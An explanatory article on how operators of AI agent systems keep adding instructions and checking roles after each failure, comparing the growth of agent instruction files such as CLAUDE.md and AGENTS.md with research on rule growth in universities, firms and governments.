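# Rule accretion: governing AI agent systems by adding a rule or a role after each failure

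## Agents, rules and roles, and the three predicted harms

Rule accretion is the buildup of rules that occurs when people add a rule after each failure and seldom remove one. Firms and public offices have long worked this way. People who run AI agents now do much the same. When an agent makes a mistake, they write another instruction for it or add a second agent to check, manage or approve its work. Research on human organizations gives reason to expect three harms: rules come to contradict one another, staff follow a rule at the expense of its purpose, and the organization copes badly with situations its rule-makers did not foresee. Measurement can partly answer whether agent systems suffer the same harms, but the measurements are recent.

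### Agents and the text they read

A language model is a program, trained on a vast amount of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. An agent is a language model that uses tools, step by step, to pursue a goal someone has given it. Hashimoto (2026), in *My AI Adoption Journey*, says an agent must at least be able to read files, run programs and make web requests. It works in a loop in which the model writes its next action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text before it writes again. For example, an agent can open an order system and cancel an order, whereas a chatbot can only explain how to do so.

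The scaffold, which many programmers call a harness, is everything around the model: the prompts, tools, roles and checks, and the code that runs them. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, also includes sandboxes (sealed-off places where an agent can run programs safely) and recovery paths for steps that fail.

In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and pass messages or files to one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer service department with separate agents for sorting enquiries, solving technical faults and handling escalated complaints. Each agent has a role, meaning a position in the system with its own instructions and a name borrowed from office work. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian,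 Gabison and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator that hands out work to a planner, a retriever and a verifier, which is an agent or program that checks another agent's work. A role is often little more than a paragraph of text and a list of permitted tools, and one model may fill several roles at once.

Standing rules usually sit in an instruction file, a text file that agents load when they start. The two common ones in programming are CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. The official *AGENTS.md* page describes the format as a README for agents, like the introductory file that programmers write for human newcomers. One sample rule on the page is to add tests for any code the agent changes, "even if nobody asked". In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular and active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found one or both files in 26.3%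 of them. Of the projects with these files, 98.2% had at least one rule, and about half had a rule on checking the work before declaring it done.

These rules reach the model only as text. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, each session begins with a fresh context, which is all the text the model can draw on when it writes its next word. The scaffold inserts a system prompt, then adds the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message. If several folders hold such files, the scaffold joins them end to end. The agent's task and everything it reads go into the same context. Anthropic describes the file as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. A written rule therefore changes how likely the model is to take certain actions, whereas an enforced check uses software to block or test an action regardless of what the model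 has decided.

Text that never enters an agent's context has no effect on it. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product without writing any code by hand, and observes that knowledge in chat threads or in people's heads effectively does not exist for the agent. An employee will probably remember a manager's correction the next day, but an agent starts its next session without the correction unless somebody, or the agent itself, has written it down where the scaffold will load it.

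### Correction after the event

Adding rules is often the main form of oversight, because people see so little of the work while it happens. The OpenAI team, which began with three engineers and later added a few more, directed the company's coding agent, Codex, for five months as it produced roughly 1,500 merged changes and about a million lines of code. Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept, and Lopopolo names human time and attention as the one truly scarce resource. Anthropic tells its users that without an automatic check "you become the verification loop", and a person has to notice every mistake.

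People can look at the results, find a fault and change the standing instructions, so that the correction reaches every later run. Offices use general rules for the same reason. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) describes Max Weber's classic analysis of bureaucracy and notes that general rules remove the need for a specific instruction in each case. *The Dynamics of Formal Organization*, a dissertation from Erasmus University Rotterdam, records the view that formal rules establish the basis for coordination and control, which an operator also wants when editing an instruction file.

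The cycle starts when somebody notices a failure, for example because a customer complains, a test breaks or a colleague rejects a change. That person then looks for the cause, perhaps in the run log, which records what the agent read, wrote and did, but much of the diagnosis is guesswork. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, points out that a bad result does not identify the instruction responsible for it, and that a model will sometimes fail at something its instructions already cover. An operator who mistakes such a lapse for a gap in the rules will write an unnecessary rule.

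The usual advice after a failure is to write something down. Anthropic recommends adding a line to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a code review catches something Claude should have known. According to InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator* (2026), each team at Anthropic keeps a CLAUDE.md that documents mistakes, and Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, tags the agent in colleagues' proposed changes so that the lesson goes into the file. At OpenAI, Lopopolo's team turns review comments and user-facing bugs into documentation or tools, and has Codex write the fix. Where an instruction seems too weak, the remedy may be to add a role. Xian and colleagues propose specialised agents, such as safety guards and "compliance officers", to critique what the worker agents do.

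The agent resumes work under the longer instructions until the next failure, when the operator repeats the process. Osmani writes that the scaffold "tightens every time the agent slips". Operators often don't test whether the remedy works. *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, a guide on the software site martinfowler.com, separates guides, such as written rules, which steer an agent before it acts, from sensors, which observe the result and help the agent correct itself. Operators who rely on guides alone get an agent that "encodes rules but never finds out whether they work".

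Hashimoto describes the habit first-hand. He writes that every line in the AGENTS.md of Ghostty, one of his projects, responds to some bad behaviour by an agent, and that the lines "almost completely resolved them all". This is his impression and he gives no counts, but a developer who works with the same agent daily is well placed to notice a recurring mistake. Some rules don't begin as responses to failure. Zarzycki found that 15.8% of instruction sets match the signature of a command that drafts the file automatically, and others share paragraphs with unrelated projects. The cycle therefore explains later additions to a file better than its initial contents.

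Each addition is easy to defend. The failure is recent and the harm is obvious, while the remedy is a sentence that takes a minute to write and needs no budget. Cherny said his team's file was about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), just over 1% of a 200,000-token context, which Claude Code supports. A new role costs more because the extra agent runs on every case it checks, but it still costs far less than a salaried supervisor.

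Deleting a rule looks much riskier than keeping it to the person who has to decide. Chakrabarti argues that adding an instruction is always easy, whereas removing one safely requires knowing why somebody wrote it, and that knowledge fades. A wrong deletion brings back a specific failure, while an unnecessary rule does a little harm across all later tasks, and nobody can trace that harm to a single line. The harm is still real, though. Anthropic advises keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because longer ones reduce adherence, and Lopopolo reports that his team tried one big AGENTS.md, which crowded out the task itself and became "a graveyard of stale rules".

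### A refund desk with five rules

The refund desk of an online shop serves here as an invented example. Its purpose is to promptly pay customers what the shop owes them. At first, two agents ran it. The intake agent reads each customer's message and writes a short case note. The refund agent decides the case, pays through the shop's payment tool and writes the reply. Over the first year, the operations manager added five rules to the instruction file, each after an incident.

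| Rule | Text in the instruction file | Incident behind it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Find the order in the order system before promising a refund. | The refund agent promised $60 to someone who had bought the item from a different shop. |
| R2 | Pay every refund to the card that paid for the order, and to no other account. | A thief got into a customer's account and talked the desk into paying a new card. |
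| R3 | Get the reviewer's approval before paying any refund above $200. | The refund agent misread a decimal point and paid $1,900 for a $19 lamp. |
| R4 | Refuse a return if the customer asks more than 30 days after delivery. | A customer sent back a winter coat in April, well worn, and got the full price. |
| R5 | When the carrier confirms that a parcel is lost, pay the refund the same day. | A customer waited three weeks for the money and then posted the whole correspondence online. |

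R3 also introduced the third agent, the reviewer, which reads the case note and proposed payment, then approves the payment or sends it back. The manager created that role the same afternoon as the rule.

Every item on the list is reasonable, and a new human clerk would probably receive a similar one. But the file holds only the middle column of the table, and the only traces of the incidents are in the manager's memory and some old emails. Real files have similar gaps. Zarzycki found that 74.0% of directives give no reason, and that only 10.8% of the projects with instruction files cite an incident or other evidence anywhere in those files.

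### What organizational research predicts

*Rule conflict* occurs when two rules apply and nobody can follow both. An office may require staff to lock client files away before they leave their desks, and also to leave at once when the fire alarm sounds. Staff can follow both rules for years, until the alarm sounds while client files are out on their desks.

*Goal displacement* means pursuing a rule or a measure instead of its purpose. In a phrase Merton quotes, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". For example, a computer help desk that must answer every request within an hour can meet its target by telling everyone that it is looking into the problem, without fixing anything.

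*Brittleness* is a sharp loss of performance in situations the rules were not written for. For example, an accounts department that reimburses taxi fares only with a paper receipt works well until taxi firms stop printing receipts. It then rejects many honest claims.

The case for expecting these harms in agents is stronger for some than for others. Rule conflict depends on the rules and the situations they apply to, so it should affect agents as readily as clerks. The case for goal displacement is weaker. Merton traces it to officials' training in discipline, promotion by seniority, pensions and pride in their craft, and an agent has no career to protect. If agents also put the rule before its purpose, something else must be the cause. Brittleness is hard to attribute to rules, because the models themselves can be brittle. Reid and colleagues use that word for models whose performance can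 change dramatically with the phrasing of a request or a variant spelling, so a refund desk might fail on an unusual case even if its rules played no part.

Researchers who favour comparing agent systems with firms accept such limits. Xian and colleagues argue that an agent system cannot simply copy the structure of a human organization, and they want principles that fit how models behave. Reid and colleagues expect some management practices, such as clear roles and permissions, to be useful, but note that agents, unlike employees, are not accountable for what they do.

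### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers who study organizations can draw on archives of rules, inspection records, surveys and case studies. If an organization kept dated versions of its rule book, researchers can count the rules it added, revised and deleted over decades. Inspection records show the violations that inspectors saw, and surveys show how employees experience the rules. Case studies examine one office or one decision closely. Merton, for example, describes the case of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship papers because the expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that the law required. The case shows that strict rule-following can produce an absurd result, but not how often it does.

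The closest equivalent to a rule archive for agents is the repository history, the complete record of changes to a software project. Chakrabarti tracked how long 247,694 individual instructions lasted in 1,867 repositories and estimated their deletion hazard, the chance that an instruction still in force is deleted in the next period. Earlier researchers had applied the same form of analysis to written organizational rules, so the comparison with human rule books is unusually direct. Like those archives, though, a repository history records what people wrote and when, but contains little evidence of whether anyone obeyed it.

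Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a defined scoring method, fill part of that gap. A researcher can run identical tasks with and without a given rule, which no one could do with a ministry. But the tasks are artificial, and Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's behaviour in a stylised test may not match its behaviour in use. Run logs from working systems would be better evidence, but companies have little reason to publish them. In July 2025, Reid and colleagues found little data on real-world failures of agent systems, partly because organizations fear for their reputations.

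Field reports such as Hashimoto's and Lopopolo's are detailed, but they come from people whose projects went well. Lopopolo also works for the company that makes Codex, though he cautions against assuming the results would carry over to other projects without similar investment. Both reports concern programming, as do the repository studies, because programmers, unlike a shop's refund desk, keep their instruction files where outsiders can read them.

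## How rules multiply in firms and bureaucracies

An old belief about bureaucracy is that existing rules lead to new ones, so a rule book grows faster as it gets longer. *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations* (Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach, 2023) traces this idea to Max Weber. One way this can happen, according to the paper, is that officials applying a new rule usually need further rules that spell out how. The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, was 906 pages long when Congress passed it, and regulations on how to carry it out later added about 10,000 pages.

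Rules could multiply at the refund desk in the same way. R3 requires the reviewer's approval for any refund above $200, but it leaves open whether two refunds of $150 on the same order count as one, and whether the limit includes postage. Either gap could cause another incident and lead to another rule.

There is also good reason to expect the opposite. An office with many rules already has one for most of the cases it handles, so its manager should need to write new rules less and less often. Researchers have tested both expectations against the archives of organizations.

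### Fewer births as the rule book fills

Schulz (1998) studied whether a large research university in the United States created rules faster or more slowly as the number of rules in force rose, an effect known as density dependence. He took his approach from population ecology, where researchers might ask whether rabbits breed more slowly when a field already holds many of them.

A simplified formula shows what is at stake:

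births per year = e^(a + bN)

Here N is the number of rules in force, a sets the pace at which an organization with no rules would start writing them, and b is the effect of density. If b is positive, rules breed rules, because each one speeds up the arrival of the next. If b is zero, new rules arrive at a constant pace. If b is negative, new rules arrive more slowly as rules accumulate, which is the pattern Schulz found.

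Suppose a new office starts by writing 20 rules a year and b is −0.01. The pace falls to about seven a year once 100 rules are in force, and to fewer than three at 200. If nobody deletes a rule, the rule book still grows without limit, but more and more slowly. It holds about 110 rules after ten years, 240 after fifty and 300 after a hundred. If the office also deletes 2% of its rules each year, the total settles near 175, where births and deletions balance. Slower births therefore prevent the runaway growth that the old belief predicts, but don't by themselves make a rule book shorter.

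Schulz attributes the slowdown to learning. As an organization adds rules, its staff handle more problems by following a set procedure. Fewer situations then seem new to them, and new situations are the main reason for writing rules. On the refund desk, R2 was meant to stop thieves, but it also covers an honest customer who asks for a refund to her husband's card, so the manager writes no new rule.

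The counts fit this explanation but don't prove it, since staff who are busy maintaining old rules may simply have less time to write new ones. *The Dynamics of Formal Organization* argues, on theoretical grounds, that handling new problems under old rules can also eventually lead people to change those rules. For example, if the refund desk starts treating gift vouchers as "orders" under R1, the manager may eventually have to rewrite R1 to define an order.

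### Stanford's rules from 1891 to 1987

James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou extended this work in a book published in 2000, which traces the history of Stanford University's written rules over almost a century. They searched a vast archive and coded rules on subjects including the student honor system, faculty tenure, accounting and purchasing, according to a review of *The Dynamics of Rules* (2003). A Finnish review of the same book, *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto* (Vakkuri, 2002), gives the results in more detail.

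Stanford added more rules than it deleted, so its rule book grew, but not exponentially. Removing old rules also led to new ones. Negative density dependence would produce this effect, because having fewer rules leaves more problems without a ready answer, and the rate of rule creation rises again. Organizations that cut rules can therefore expect new ones to replace some of them.

Stanford added administrative rules, which cover matters such as budgets, buildings and staff, after people at the university noticed problems they considered important. These rules followed cuts in public funding, tighter outside regulation, rising student numbers and the founding of new departments. Academic rules, which cover degrees, teaching duties and appointments, depended less on such events, although new legislation also led to some of them. Many of the university's regulations go back to decisions made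 in the late 1960s, when students protested against the Vietnam War.

Attention also affected how rules changed after they were adopted. Related rules tended to change at around the same time, presumably because people revising one noticed problems in the others. A rule that the university had often changed was more likely to change again. Vakkuri compares such rules to perennial favourites that keep coming up for reform.

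The size of the university had no direct effect, even though Stanford grew from 500 students to more than 12,000 and large organizations have a reputation for red tape. March and his co-authors suspect that earlier researchers confused size with history, since big organizations have usually had longer to collect rules. The age of the rule regime, their term for a period in which one basic framework governs the rules, did matter. Stanford's main administrative regime began with an administrative guide in 1961. Within a regime, the people in charge regard the rules they have made as sensible, and they write and revise fewer rules than when the whole framework changes.

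All of this evidence comes from the written rules of one university. Vakkuri points out that unwritten rules can matter far more in practice. A drop in the number of new written rules could therefore mean that staff had settled more matters informally, which archives would not show.

### Growth inside existing rules

Counting only new rules also misses much of the work people do on rules. *Changing national rules*, a study of Dutch higher education law between 1960 and 2004, notes that changes to existing rules are more common than new rules or repeals. *The Dynamics of Formal Organization* reports that Beck and Kieser identified 246 personnel rules in a German bank and found that the bank had changed them about 655 times in 18 years. That is about 36 changes a year, or two to three per rule over the period.

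The evidence on whether rules become more stable over time is mixed. *The Complexity of Rule Systems, Experience, and Organizational Learning*, which analyses every change to personnel rules in a German bank from 1970 to 1989, found that experience made both individual rules and the whole system more stable. At Stanford, frequent past changes were associated with more future changes. A difference in method may explain part of this disagreement. The German analysis used fixed effects, a statistical technique that here compares each rule with its own earlier record. Without such a correction, a few badly designed rules that need constant repair can make it look as if revision itself causes more revision.

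Longer rules at the bank were also more likely to change. A larger rule system did not seem to hold back learning, although the researchers had assumed it would. In a study of UNESCO's World Heritage programme covering 1977 to 2004, *The Dynamics of Formal Organization* finds that cultural differences among the rule-makers tended to delay changes.

Revision matters when measuring growth because a rule can get longer without being counted as a new one. *Investigating drivers of the EU rule stock*, by Van Hal, shows how far the measures can diverge. The European Union has adopted fewer legal acts a year in recent times, but the number of sentences in force that oblige somebody to do something has risen continuously in the two policy areas covered, energy and economic and monetary affairs. That rise has been faster in recent years. Van Hal counted these sentences because acts differ greatly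 in length and many stay in force for decades. A computer program found the sentences by searching for "shall" or "must", and Van Hal then worked out how many were still in force each year.

This is a problem for Schulz's result too. If the university kept adding text to its existing rules, its rule book could have grown steadily even as it created fewer new ones.

### A water law that shrank

The clearest evidence that rules don't inevitably multiply comes from a regional water law. In *Weber and Legal Rule Evolution*, Jennings, Schulz and colleagues (2005) followed every section of the law over 90 years to see whether legal rules multiply and become ever more refined, as they had found bureaucratic rules to do. Instead, both the number of sections and the amount of text fell over the period as a whole.

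The law expanded slowly for a time, collapsed rapidly, and then began to expand again. Biologists and political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, in which long stretches of small changes are interrupted by sudden large ones. Most of the expansion came from revisions to existing sections, so it would not appear in a record of new rules alone. By the end of the 90 years, the law was smaller and tighter, and its parts had more distinct functions.

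Jennings and colleagues used separate statistical models for births and revisions, and linked the expansion to shocks such as war, changes in political parties, and court decisions that interpreted the law. Weber would have expected these causes but not the outcome. In a later study, Schulz, Jennings and Patient (2008) describe a law's evolution as an interplay between rules and problems, in which lawmakers act on a section only after problems have accumulated around it and somebody has recognised them.

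Later writers have sometimes made these findings sound more uniform than they are. Hinterleitner and colleagues list the water law study among works that suggest rule stocks have increased substantially. Van Hal cites it, together with the Stanford book, to support the idea that rules breed rules. The water law did go through phases of growth, but it ended up shorter than it began, and the later summaries leave this out.

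### Rules that arrive from outside

Schulz's learning explanation works best for an organization that writes rules about its own problems, but many firms also have to respond to rules written by others. In *Do rules breed rules?*, Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn (2018) used archival records and interviews to study Gasunie, a heavily regulated Dutch gas transport company. They were interested in what they call vertical cascades, in which a European rule leads to a national rule, which leads to further rules inside the company.

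Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn found in the archives that the number of rules had increased substantially at every level. Their interviews supported the view that policymakers at the different levels shared responsibility for the excess rules and the red tape these caused within Gasunie. The case for a cascade depends largely on those interviews, because parallel growth at three levels could also come from a common cause, such as the opening of energy markets, which would call for new rules at all three levels.

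Rules can keep multiplying inside companies after the state removes its own. *How deregulation can become overregulation*, a study of fish farming and coastal transport in Norway, examines reforms in which the state withdraws detailed safety rules and requires each company to set up its own safety management system. People who worked in the two industries said that internal rules were growing rapidly and included procedures that fitted the work badly.

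### Governments that add more than they remove

Political scientists have measured growth on a larger scale, using the term policy accumulation for the continuous addition of policies without a matching reduction in old ones. For each policy area, researchers draw up a grid that lists the issues a government could address on one side and the means it could use, such as subsidies, bans and information campaigns, on the other. They then measure the share of the grid that a country has filled. Counting laws would be less accurate, because one landmark law may introduce dozens of measures while another only amends an earlier text.

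Hinterleitner and colleagues report that Italy's environmental policies filled 5% of the grid in 1976 and 37% in 2018. Across 21 wealthy countries, the average share filled by environmental policies grew fivefold between 1976 and 2020. The trend is strong, but the share cannot exceed 100%, so it could not show endless growth even if that were happening. Environmental policy also started from very little, so a large multiple was easier to reach.

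The explanations for this growth are mostly political. Citizens demand protection from new dangers, and politicians facing an election like to have a new measure to show for their time in office. If a bill needs the consent of many groups, each can ask for an extra provision or exception in return. Existing policies also gain supporters who organize to defend them, so politicians lose more votes by abolishing a policy as time passes. Hinterleitner and colleagues add that modern governments separate the people who write policies from those who carry them out, which lets the writers pass the burden on to the people who carry them out.

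Adam, Hurka and colleagues find in *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* that governments produce policies faster than they end them in nearly all policy areas and developed democracies. They worry about overloading the officials who must apply the policies, but they don't regard accumulation as a mistake. Much of it has brought cleaner rivers, better public health and stronger individual rights, and few people would want to return to the environmental policy of the 1950s. Growth in the number of rules therefore doesn't prove waste, because a government may have more rules now that it deals with problems it used to ignore.

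### Why people add more readily than they remove

Politics cannot be the whole explanation, because people seem to prefer adding even when they have no voters or interest groups to please. Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse and colleagues tested this in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), a set of experiments published in *Nature*. Participants could solve everyday tasks, such as improving a travel itinerary or making a pattern symmetrical, by adding something or taking something away.

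Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* reports results from two experiments. In one, people had to make a grid of coloured squares symmetrical. Of 94 participants, 73 added squares, 18 removed them and three rearranged the existing ones. In the other, a single block in one corner held up the flat roof of a Lego structure. Participants earned a dollar for making the roof stable, minus ten cents for each block they added. The cheapest solution was to remove the corner block and let the roof rest on the wide pillar below. Of the 98 participants told only about the cost of adding blocks, 40 found this solution. Of the 99 who were also told that removing blocks was free, 60 did.

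That reminder gave participants no information about the structure that they could not already see, so many of the others had probably never thought of removing anything. Practice also helped, but a heavier mental load made people less likely to see the simpler answer. An operator who edits an instruction file just after an incident, with customers waiting, is probably under that kind of load.

The researchers also looked at a real organization whose incoming leader had asked people how to improve it. According to UVA's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, an interview with members of the team, people made eight suggestions to add something for every one to remove something. A leader who asks for ideas is therefore likely to hear mostly additions. The ratio does not show that people overlooked better ideas, because the organization may have needed more of many things.

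Other researchers doubt that the bias is as general as the original experiments suggest. *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* points out that the figurine drew attention to the front of the Lego tower, where participants could only add blocks. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* reports mixed results from repeating two of the experiments. Adults doing the grid task showed no preference for adding. In the Lego task, a preference appeared only when the researchers grouped purely additive solutions with those that both added and removed blocks. They concluded that the bias depends heavily on the task, and on participants' age and culture.

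In organizations, though, people may keep a rule even when they have thought of removing it. Research on workplace safety documents how this happens. Drew Rae and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make the actual work safer. RMIT, an Australian university, quotes this definition in a position paper. Because the definition includes roles, the role of a second inspector who never finds anything the first has missed would also count as clutter.

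Clutter can be duplication, such as entering the same information on two forms, or purely symbolic activity. *What is safety clutter?*, a podcast episode about the 2018 paper, also names generalization, in which an organization extends a precaution to work that doesn't need it. The refund desk's R4 is an example. Because of one worn coat, the desk now refuses every late return, including a lamp still in its sealed box.

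Rules are often generalized after an accident. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes research showing that serious events in the construction industry led to blanket requirements, which then burdened work where the danger did not exist. A safety coordinator told the researchers that one generic policy was still in place although it "does not match what we actually do now". Nobody had decided to keep that policy for its benefits.

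Organizations require less proof to add a safety activity than to remove one. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* quotes the finding that none of the organizations studied demanded evidence before adding an activity, while removing one was harder. According to the same research, attempts to simplify may create more clutter. If a manager merges three narrow rules into one broad rule, the rule book gets shorter, but each requirement may now apply to more people.

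The evidence for safety clutter is weaker than the counts of rules at universities. It depends on someone judging that an activity contributes nothing to safety, and a precaution against rare accidents will look useless in most years. Hinterleitner and colleagues similarly note that rule counts cannot distinguish superfluous rules from necessary ones. They cite the public administration scholar Leisha DeHart-Davis, who calls effective rules "green tape" and warns against cutting rules without knowing what they do.

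### When growth slows, continues or collapses

Research on organizations suggests that rule-writing is most likely to slow where the people who write the rules also deal with the problems, and where those problems keep returning in familiar forms, so that an old rule has a good chance of covering a new case. Stable leadership also helps, because rule-makers rarely see much wrong with a system they built themselves. A change in leadership or outside law can start another round of rule-writing at any time.

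The number of rules is more likely to grow steadily where demands keep coming from outside and the people who write the rules don't have to work under them. A ministry that passes a new requirement down to local offices does little of the extra work itself. If every old rule also has a group ready to defend it, few rules will be deleted, and even a modest number of new ones will keep the total rising.

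Collapse is the hardest outcome to predict. Jennings and colleagues' models account for births and revisions, but account less well for sudden cuts. One plausible condition for collapse is that somebody has the power to replace the whole text at once. A legislature can pass a new water act in a single vote, whereas an office that reviews its rules one at a time has to justify each deletion separately.

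Agent systems combine features of all three settings. The refund desk's operations manager writes rules for problems close at hand, which should help slow the growth of rules, and could replace the entire instruction file in an afternoon. But the manager does not have to follow the rules, and customers will keep bringing new kinds of complaint. Schulz's explanation also assumes that an existing rule resolves the cases it covers. Given the lapses Chakrabarti describes, an agent's instruction file can keep growing even when no new kind of problem appears.

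## How instruction files for agents grow

Programmers' instruction files grow on average, but many barely change, and growth seems to slow with time. Chakrabarti found that the average file held 226% more instructions at its peak than in its first version, but the median file with at least two versions grew by only about 19%. The figures differ because averaging percentages gives great weight to files that start small. A file that goes from two instructions to twenty, for example, counts as a 900% rise. Among repositories with more than one recorded version, 64.3% gained instructions and 26.6% lost them.

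### What happens to a single instruction

Chakrabarti split each file into single instructions, such as one to run the tests, because a count of changed lines cannot show whether somebody deleted an instruction or only reworded it. A program then matched the instructions from one version to the next, allowing for small changes in wording. In a hand-checked sample, every match the program made was correct, and it found 93% of the true matches. It counts a missed match as a deletion and an addition, so the true number of deletions is probably a little lower than the recorded one.

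At the end of the record, the median file held 39 instructions, and a tenth of files held about 131 or more. The average length of an instruction never rose by more than about 10%, so files grew mostly because people added new instructions. Excluding wholesale rewrites, each commit (a saved set of changes) that touched an instruction file added a net 4.7 instructions on average.

About half of the 247,694 instructions had disappeared by the end of the record. Wholesale rewrites account for 67.2% of these disappearances. Chakrabarti counts a commit as a wholesale rewrite if it removes at least three quarters of the instructions in a file that holds five or more. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and nearly a third of rewrites left the file empty. People mentioned that the file had grown too long or needed trimming in only 5.0% of 1,018 rewrite messages, and never mentioned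 that it had stopped working.

The files then started to grow again. Chakrabarti followed 52 files for ten commits on either side of their first rewrite and found that they grew 2.8% per commit before it and 4.8% after it. The rate rose partly because the files were smaller after the rewrite. If the median file held 100 instructions just before the rewrite, it had gained about 21 over the previous ten commits. The rewrite cut it to 27, and it gained only about 12 over the next ten. Longer periods better support the claim that growth continued undiminished. Files gained an average of 35 instructions before any rewrite, 37 after a first one and 40 after a second.

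### From a forgotten reason to a longer file

Chakrabarti attributes the growth to people forgetting why rules were added. For example, the refund desk's R4 refuses returns after 30 days. A manager who remembers the worn coat that led to R4 can delete the rule once the warehouse starts inspecting returned goods. A successor who never heard about the coat has only the rule, and would have to experiment to find out what happens without it.

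That experiment is hard because rules overlap. If two rules each prevent the same mistake, it comes back only when both are removed. A thorough test would have to try every combination of rules kept and dropped, which means 32 combinations for the refund desk's five rules and about 550 billion for the 39 instructions in a median file. Nobody will run a test that large, so people tend to keep rules even when they no longer know the reasons for them.

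The model turns this into a formula for the deletion hazard:

h(a) = s × e^(−ba)

Here a is the instruction's age in commits, s is the chance that it turns out to be superfluous, and e^(−ba) is the chance that somebody can still recover the reason for it. Chakrabarti fitted the formula to the deletions in each repository and combined the results, which gave s = 0.072 and b = 0.222. With those values, the chance of recovering a reason halves every 3.1 commits.

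Suppose a team adds 100 rules at once. At the next commit the hazard is 0.072 × e^(−0.222), or about 5.8%, so the team deletes about six of them. The hazard falls to 4.6% at the second commit and 3.7% at the third, and the team deletes four more rules and then three more. The table compares this team with one that never forgets, whose hazard stays at 5.8%.

| Commits since the team added 100 rules | Rules left if the hazard falls with age | Rules left if the hazard stays at 5.8% |
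|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 94 |
| 5 | 82 | 74 |
| 10 | 77 | 55 |
| 20 | 75 | 30 |
| 50 | 74 | 5 |

The forgetful team ends up keeping an average of 74.5 of its 100 rules, which is the source of Chakrabarti's estimate that people never delete 74.5% of instructions. If that team adds four rules at every commit, about three of them stay for good, so its file holds about 300 rules after 100 commits and keeps growing at the same rate. The team that never forgets also adds four rules per commit, but its file levels off at about 70.

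When a wholesale rewrite removes an instruction, the estimate doesn't count it as a deletion and treats the instruction's record as ending there. The figure therefore describes how rarely people delete rules one at a time, and doesn't mean that three quarters of instructions last for ever.

### How well forgetting fits the evidence

The older an instruction is, the less likely it is to be deleted in a given period. This counts against the explanation that people mainly delete outdated rules, since older rules would then be more likely to go. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, as one would expect if they remember why they wrote them. Chakrabarti found some sign of another possible explanation, that people have a fixed amount of time for tidying and spread it more thinly as a file grows, but older instructions were still less likely to be deleted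 after allowing for file size.

The idea that people delete bad instructions early and keep good ones is harder to dismiss. The hazard of deletion would then fall with age even if nobody forgot anything, and a long file might consist largely of useful rules. Chakrabarti rejects this explanation because its curve fits badly under the main estimation method. Under a second method, it comes much closer to the fit for forgetting, scoring 0.54 against 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

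The supposed forgetting is also puzzlingly fast. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered 2,303 instruction files and was the source of Chakrabarti's list of repositories. The median gap between edits was about a day for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, and about three days for the instruction files of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. At that pace, people would forget half of their reasons within three to nine days. Few programmers forget that quickly, but agents could, because they edit some of these files and keep no memory between sessions.

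Few instructions include a written reason. Chakrabarti found a phrase such as "because" or "so that" in only 0.9% of instructions. Files that had ever contained such a phrase were a third less likely to be rewritten, after allowing for size and age. Zarzycki found reasons in about a quarter of directives, so the share depends heavily on what counts as a reason.

All this evidence is correlational. Nobody asked the maintainers what they remembered, and the model is used to infer forgetting from the pattern of deletions. Chakrabarti bases the causal claim on a separate experiment with recorded reasons.

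### Growth that slows down

In Chakrabarti's own data, growth slows over a file's lifetime. The average file was 102% larger than its first version after a quarter of its lifetime, 179% larger after half, 206% after three quarters and 222% at the end. Growth thus fell from 102 percentage points in the first quarter to 16 in the last. The model implies steady growth, because additions continue and a fixed share of them stay, and steady growth would have added about 55 points per quarter.

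Rewrites may account for part of the difference, because the curve includes them and the model does not. If the curve measures lifetimes in days rather than commits, less frequent editing would also flatten it. Smaller additions are an unlikely cause, because people add about 10% more instructions per commit for each doubling in file size.

Whether a file grows without limit also depends on how fast the deletion hazard falls as instructions age. In the main analysis, the second-best curve also falls with age, but so slowly that people would eventually delete every instruction and the file would settle at a stable size. It fits much worse, scoring 0.29 against the best curve's 0.82. Still, the "never" in the 74.5% estimate is extrapolated from files that are at most a few years old.

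### Files that people leave alone

Many instruction files never grow. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, collected 12,110 files in an older format for the code editor Cursor. Of these, 67.3% never changed after they were created, and only 5.1% were updated more than four times. Most belonged to small projects with a single contributor, which may have been brief experiments.

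Instruction files often go unchanged in larger projects too. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of 155 AGENTS.md files from popular, mature projects had never changed and 23% had changed once. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which used a later sample of 1,000 repositories, reports a single recorded modification for 40.4% of the files analysed. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found more activity: between 59% and 67% of files appeared in more than one commit, depending on the tool.

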